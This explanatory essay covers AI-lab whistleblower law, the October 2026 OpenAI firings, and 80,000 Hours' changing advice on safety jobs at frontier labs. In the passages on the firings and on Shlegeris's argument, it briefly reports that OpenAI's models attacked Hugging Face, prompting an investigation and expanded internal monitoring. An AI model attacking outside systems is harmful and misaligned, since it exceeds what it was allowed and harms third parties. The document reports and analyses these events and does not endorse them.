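In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency. The exit papers that Vox published support only part of the complaint. They made leavers give up any money an agency might recover on their behalf, but explicitly let them give information to any state or federal agency. The complaint also concerned other agreements, so the papers don't refute it.

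California has since protected some lab employees through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a frontier lab may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act's transparency rules, and it may not use a contract to prevent such a report. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone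 who uses it monthly updates.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow in two ways. First, it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Second, it covers only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to look into the problem, which leaves out journalists and outside researchers. SB 53 also does not ban nondisparagement agreements as such, so former staff's freedom to criticise a lab in public still depends heavily on the labs' own promises.

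The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect whistleblowers throughout the country who develop or deploy AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and 22 groups wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in June 2026, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on the tracking site wtfvote.us, still listed no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

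### The firings of October 2026

People who still work at a lab can also lose their jobs, and some have got into trouble without going to the press. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that, while on the Superalignment team, he received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with OpenAI's board. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued Elon Musk's xAI in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns.

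The most disputed case began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and of breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publish details of any violation.

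Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and had not leaked a story about its models to the press. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety groups, though he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked to have it removed. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she said she reported within minutes.

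Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing more confidential material, and the three have an interest in how the story looks. The company seems unlikely to fire people merely for voicing concern, since 394 of its employees had signed a petition in July for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The three had in common, apart from Wang, that they passed information between the company and outside safety researchers. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, even a careful employee might not have known what was allowed.

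Departing staff, at least, no longer seem to be silenced as they were in 2024. All three were criticising OpenAI under their own names within about a week of their dismissal. People in such jobs would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but the act would not protect a conversation with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of the company. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives are closer to what the act protects, if he was reporting a danger or violation of the kind it describes.

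## How did advice about taking a lab safety job change?

People deciding whether to apply for a lab safety job must work from this incomplete evidence, and many turn to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to do as much good as possible with their careers. It considers an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems, reviews frontier-lab jobs as a career path, and lists some of the labs' vacancies on its job board. After the breakup, it became much warier of OpenAI but kept recommending safety jobs there.

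### The review before and after

On 9 May 2024, five days before Sutskever and Leike resigned, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". The charity said it wasn't sure and declined to recommend one of the three over the others. It listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages of working at a lab.

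The charity published a substantial revision in August under a new title, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* It explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had decided on the update in May because the past year's events had made it more concerned. The new version no longer listed the chance to shape the lab's approach as an advantage. The charity now wrote that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job, though it could be a bonus for someone who had another way of doing good there. It also added a disadvantage, that money and social pressure might make it harder to think objectively about the risks.

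The revised review raised specific concerns about OpenAI, including the unmet compute pledge and the loss of the Superalignment team. Another concern was that during the board crisis Altman had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them. The charity warned readers that a lab's employees are mostly honest but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", and told them to look for costly signals, such as big expenditures, instead of relying on statements.

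This is good advice, but it's easy to misapply, because the test works only if the reader counts what a lab has already spent. The July 2023 promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute was only an announcement, though it looked like such a signal. OpenAI would have given up the compute later, when executives handed over the chips.

Both versions gave the same overall verdict, "it's complicated", and said that some safety roles may be among the most valuable jobs anywhere, because a person in one can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. Both also rated the labs highly for career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that help a person do more later. Both advised readers to avoid many other lab jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the company, though the August list of these jobs was longer and included design, HR and operations.

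The charity discloses its ties to Anthropic in a footnote to a linked article by Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The May version mentioned only the funding. The revised version adds that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky didn't write the review, and the charity criticised OpenAI despite Amodei's equity in it. Still, the review cites an outside ranking that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks, and readers would do well to check that comparison elsewhere.

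### The dispute over the job board

Job boards mostly list jobs without the long warnings a review can include. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the charity should stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. OpenAI had broken its promise of compute to the Superalignment team and used secret agreements to keep former staff quiet, and several employees had left because they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Arnold accepted that some people might still do good there. But they would need a plan for dealing with the company's culture and the strength to keep their own judgement under pressure, and he didn't expect a job board to select for either.

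Arnold also worried about safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work to gain trust or recruits. He guessed, with 60 percent confidence, that an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher described a capabilities job with some token language about alignment. He asked how the charity would know if OpenAI were labelling unhelpful jobs "alignment".

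Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied the same day. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes thought security staff did good even at a reckless company, because the world is better off if nobody steals the company's models. He also defended the safety jobs, even if the teams lacked political power and had "to play second fiddle to capabilities work".

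When pressed, Barnes said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. These tests might catch a fake safety team, but Superalignment would have passed both. It published its main result five months after it was set up, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI weakened the team's stated goal before closing it. The events of 2024 had just exposed the danger that a team doing real safety research could still be short of chips and about to lose its leaders.

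Another commenter raised the replaceability argument, that OpenAI will fill the job anyway, so it is better to have someone in it who cares about safety. Arnold answered that caring about safety hadn't seemed to help people much at OpenAI, and that the company was good at steering competent people into harmful work. 80,000 Hours rejects a related argument, that taking a harmful job does no real damage because somebody else would have done it. It thinks the person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and that the labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent.

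If a new hire would do 10 units of good and the runner-up would do 8, taking the job adds 2 units of good. If the work is harmful, and the new hire would do 10 units of harm and the runner-up 8, taking the job adds 2 units of harm. Replaceability makes the effect smaller in both cases, but whether the effect is good or bad still depends on the work. The replaceability argument is stronger when the runner-up would approach the work differently, but the runner-up for a place on an alignment team is probably worried about AI too.

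A commenter, Elizabeth, asked who would benefit from seeing the listing. She argued that anyone able to do important safety research at OpenAI already knows about the company, so the listing would mainly sway people who were hesitating, by signaling the charity's approval. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not have thought of applying. Jeff Kaufman, who had disagreed with her on other points, said he wouldn't object to dropping the safety jobs on those grounds. This is probably the best argument for removing the jobs, since it holds even if they are good.

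The board kept the listings but changed its wording. In early July it still said "we recommend specific positions" at OpenAI. By 8 August it said only that it "posted" them, warned of "concerns about doing harm", and mentioned concerns about the company's HR practices. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers it had concerns about OpenAI's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It still listed 30 safety, policy and security jobs, because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade and such work could then be extremely important.

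### Where the leavers went

Leike went to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job". Schulman also moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. These moves are much stronger evidence against OpenAI than against lab work in general. But all three had chosen to work at a lab before, so we can't learn much from their choices about whether sceptics of all labs are right.

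Others left the labs altogether. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Whether people stayed at labs probably depended partly on their kind of work, since alignment experiments need advanced models and many chips, while forecasting and policy work benefit more from independence.

### Is it worth being one of a few?

Buck Shlegeris made the best case for joining even a careless lab in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a rushed company that says it cares about AI risk but does little about it, where only ten employees are seriously worried about misaligned models. They can't slow the company down, but they can gather evidence of danger, do alignment research and put safety measures in place, as long as these need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. Outside researchers can help by developing methods for the ten to use. Shlegeris thought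 ten such people were much better than none, and he usually advised people against leaving a lab that had very few safety staff.

This reverses the usual advice to choose the most responsible company. Shlegeris thought one more person trying to put safety measures in place would matter much less at Anthropic, where many others would already be trying.

His critics doubted that the ten would get much done. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them with 3 percent of the company's compute, which is more than Superalignment reportedly received even with a cofounder as one of its leaders. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed 0.3 percent, though he thought that was enough for some useful work. He also argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work. One possible exception was checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact. OpenAI expanded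 its monitoring in 2026, but only after its models had attacked Hugging Face. That suggests a small team may achieve most by having a method ready when an accident makes executives willing to spend resources on it.

Joe Carlsmith gave a more personal account in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway because he expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, for example by sharing safety research and supporting regulation. He also thought his work there could be worth doing even if he was wrong about the company.

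Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that a salary and equity could distort his judgement. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He was also wary of arguments for joining that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. That caution seems wise after 2024, when Superalignment's plans depended on OpenAI giving up chips that its products could use.

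Some people think no lab job is justified. In the job-board debate, Geoffrey Miller argued that a decade of trying to influence labs from inside had failed, and that people worried about extinction should stigmatise the whole industry so that it loses talent and money. In his view, recommending some lab jobs would undermine that message. Carlsmith responded to a similar view by arguing that the world needs to learn how to make advanced AI safe as well as restrain it, since a pause mainly buys time for that research. Miller's plan also requires many people to refuse lab jobs, and one applicant's refusal contributes very little. But that is true of most boycotts, and it doesn't show that Miller is wrong about what people worried about extinction should do as a group.

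During the same debate, Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, offered a more practical test by asking what he would warn a friend about before they joined OpenAI. He said he would warn them that the company was willing to threaten millions of dollars of stock it had already paid. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he advised treating a PhD as a place to learn and leaving early if something better came along. The same approach would suit a lab job, though unvested equity makes leaving harder.

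By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also advising people who already worked at frontier labs. Its page *What should you do next?* told them that they had "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gave the example of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities had led to clarifications and commitments. This fits with the 2024 warning about culture, because people can use the influence they have even if they didn't take the job to get it.

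### An invented job offer

Suppose a frontier lab offers a place on its eight-person alignment team to an engineer who now tests models at a non-profit. She would earn $300,000 a year plus equity that vests over four years. She spends $5,000 a month and has $60,000 in savings. The recruiter says the team has a commitment of "5 percent of our current compute". She should ask at least five questions before accepting:

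- How much compute did the team receive last quarter, and how often did executives refuse its requests for more? Superalignment had a famous promise and, according to Kahn's sources, routine refusals. Like the 2023 pledge, a share of "current" compute will also shrink relative to the total as the lab grows.
- Who can overrule the team, and who would defend it if its head left? Most of Kahn's sources said that access to chips got worse once Sutskever was gone. She could ask for an example of a dispute that the team won.
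- What may she publish, and who decides? Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly over limits on publishing. Carlsmith settled this before he started, agreeing that Anthropic would approve only what he wrote about his work there.
- What will the lab ask her to sign when she leaves, and can it stop her from selling vested equity? OpenAI's staff discovered the answers in 2024, on their way out. She should read the equity documents and the standard exit papers now, preferably with a lawyer.
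- How long could she manage without the job? Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth in order to speak freely, and few people could do the same. Her savings would last twelve months, the top of the six-to-twelve-month range that 80,000 Hours suggested in May 2024. If her spending rose to $15,000 a month, they would last four.

Suppose the lab puts the publication terms in writing and shows her acceptable exit papers, but won't say how much compute the team has received. She can protect her savings by living on much less than the salary and treating the equity as worthless until she sells it. The compute will depend on executives who may change their minds after she arrives, so she should plan for much less than the recruiter suggested. If her experiments would still be worth doing with a third of the promised compute, and she couldn't do them at the non-profit, she has a good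 reason to accept. If they need the full 5 percent, she would be relying on the kind of promise that failed Superalignment, and she should probably stay where she is.
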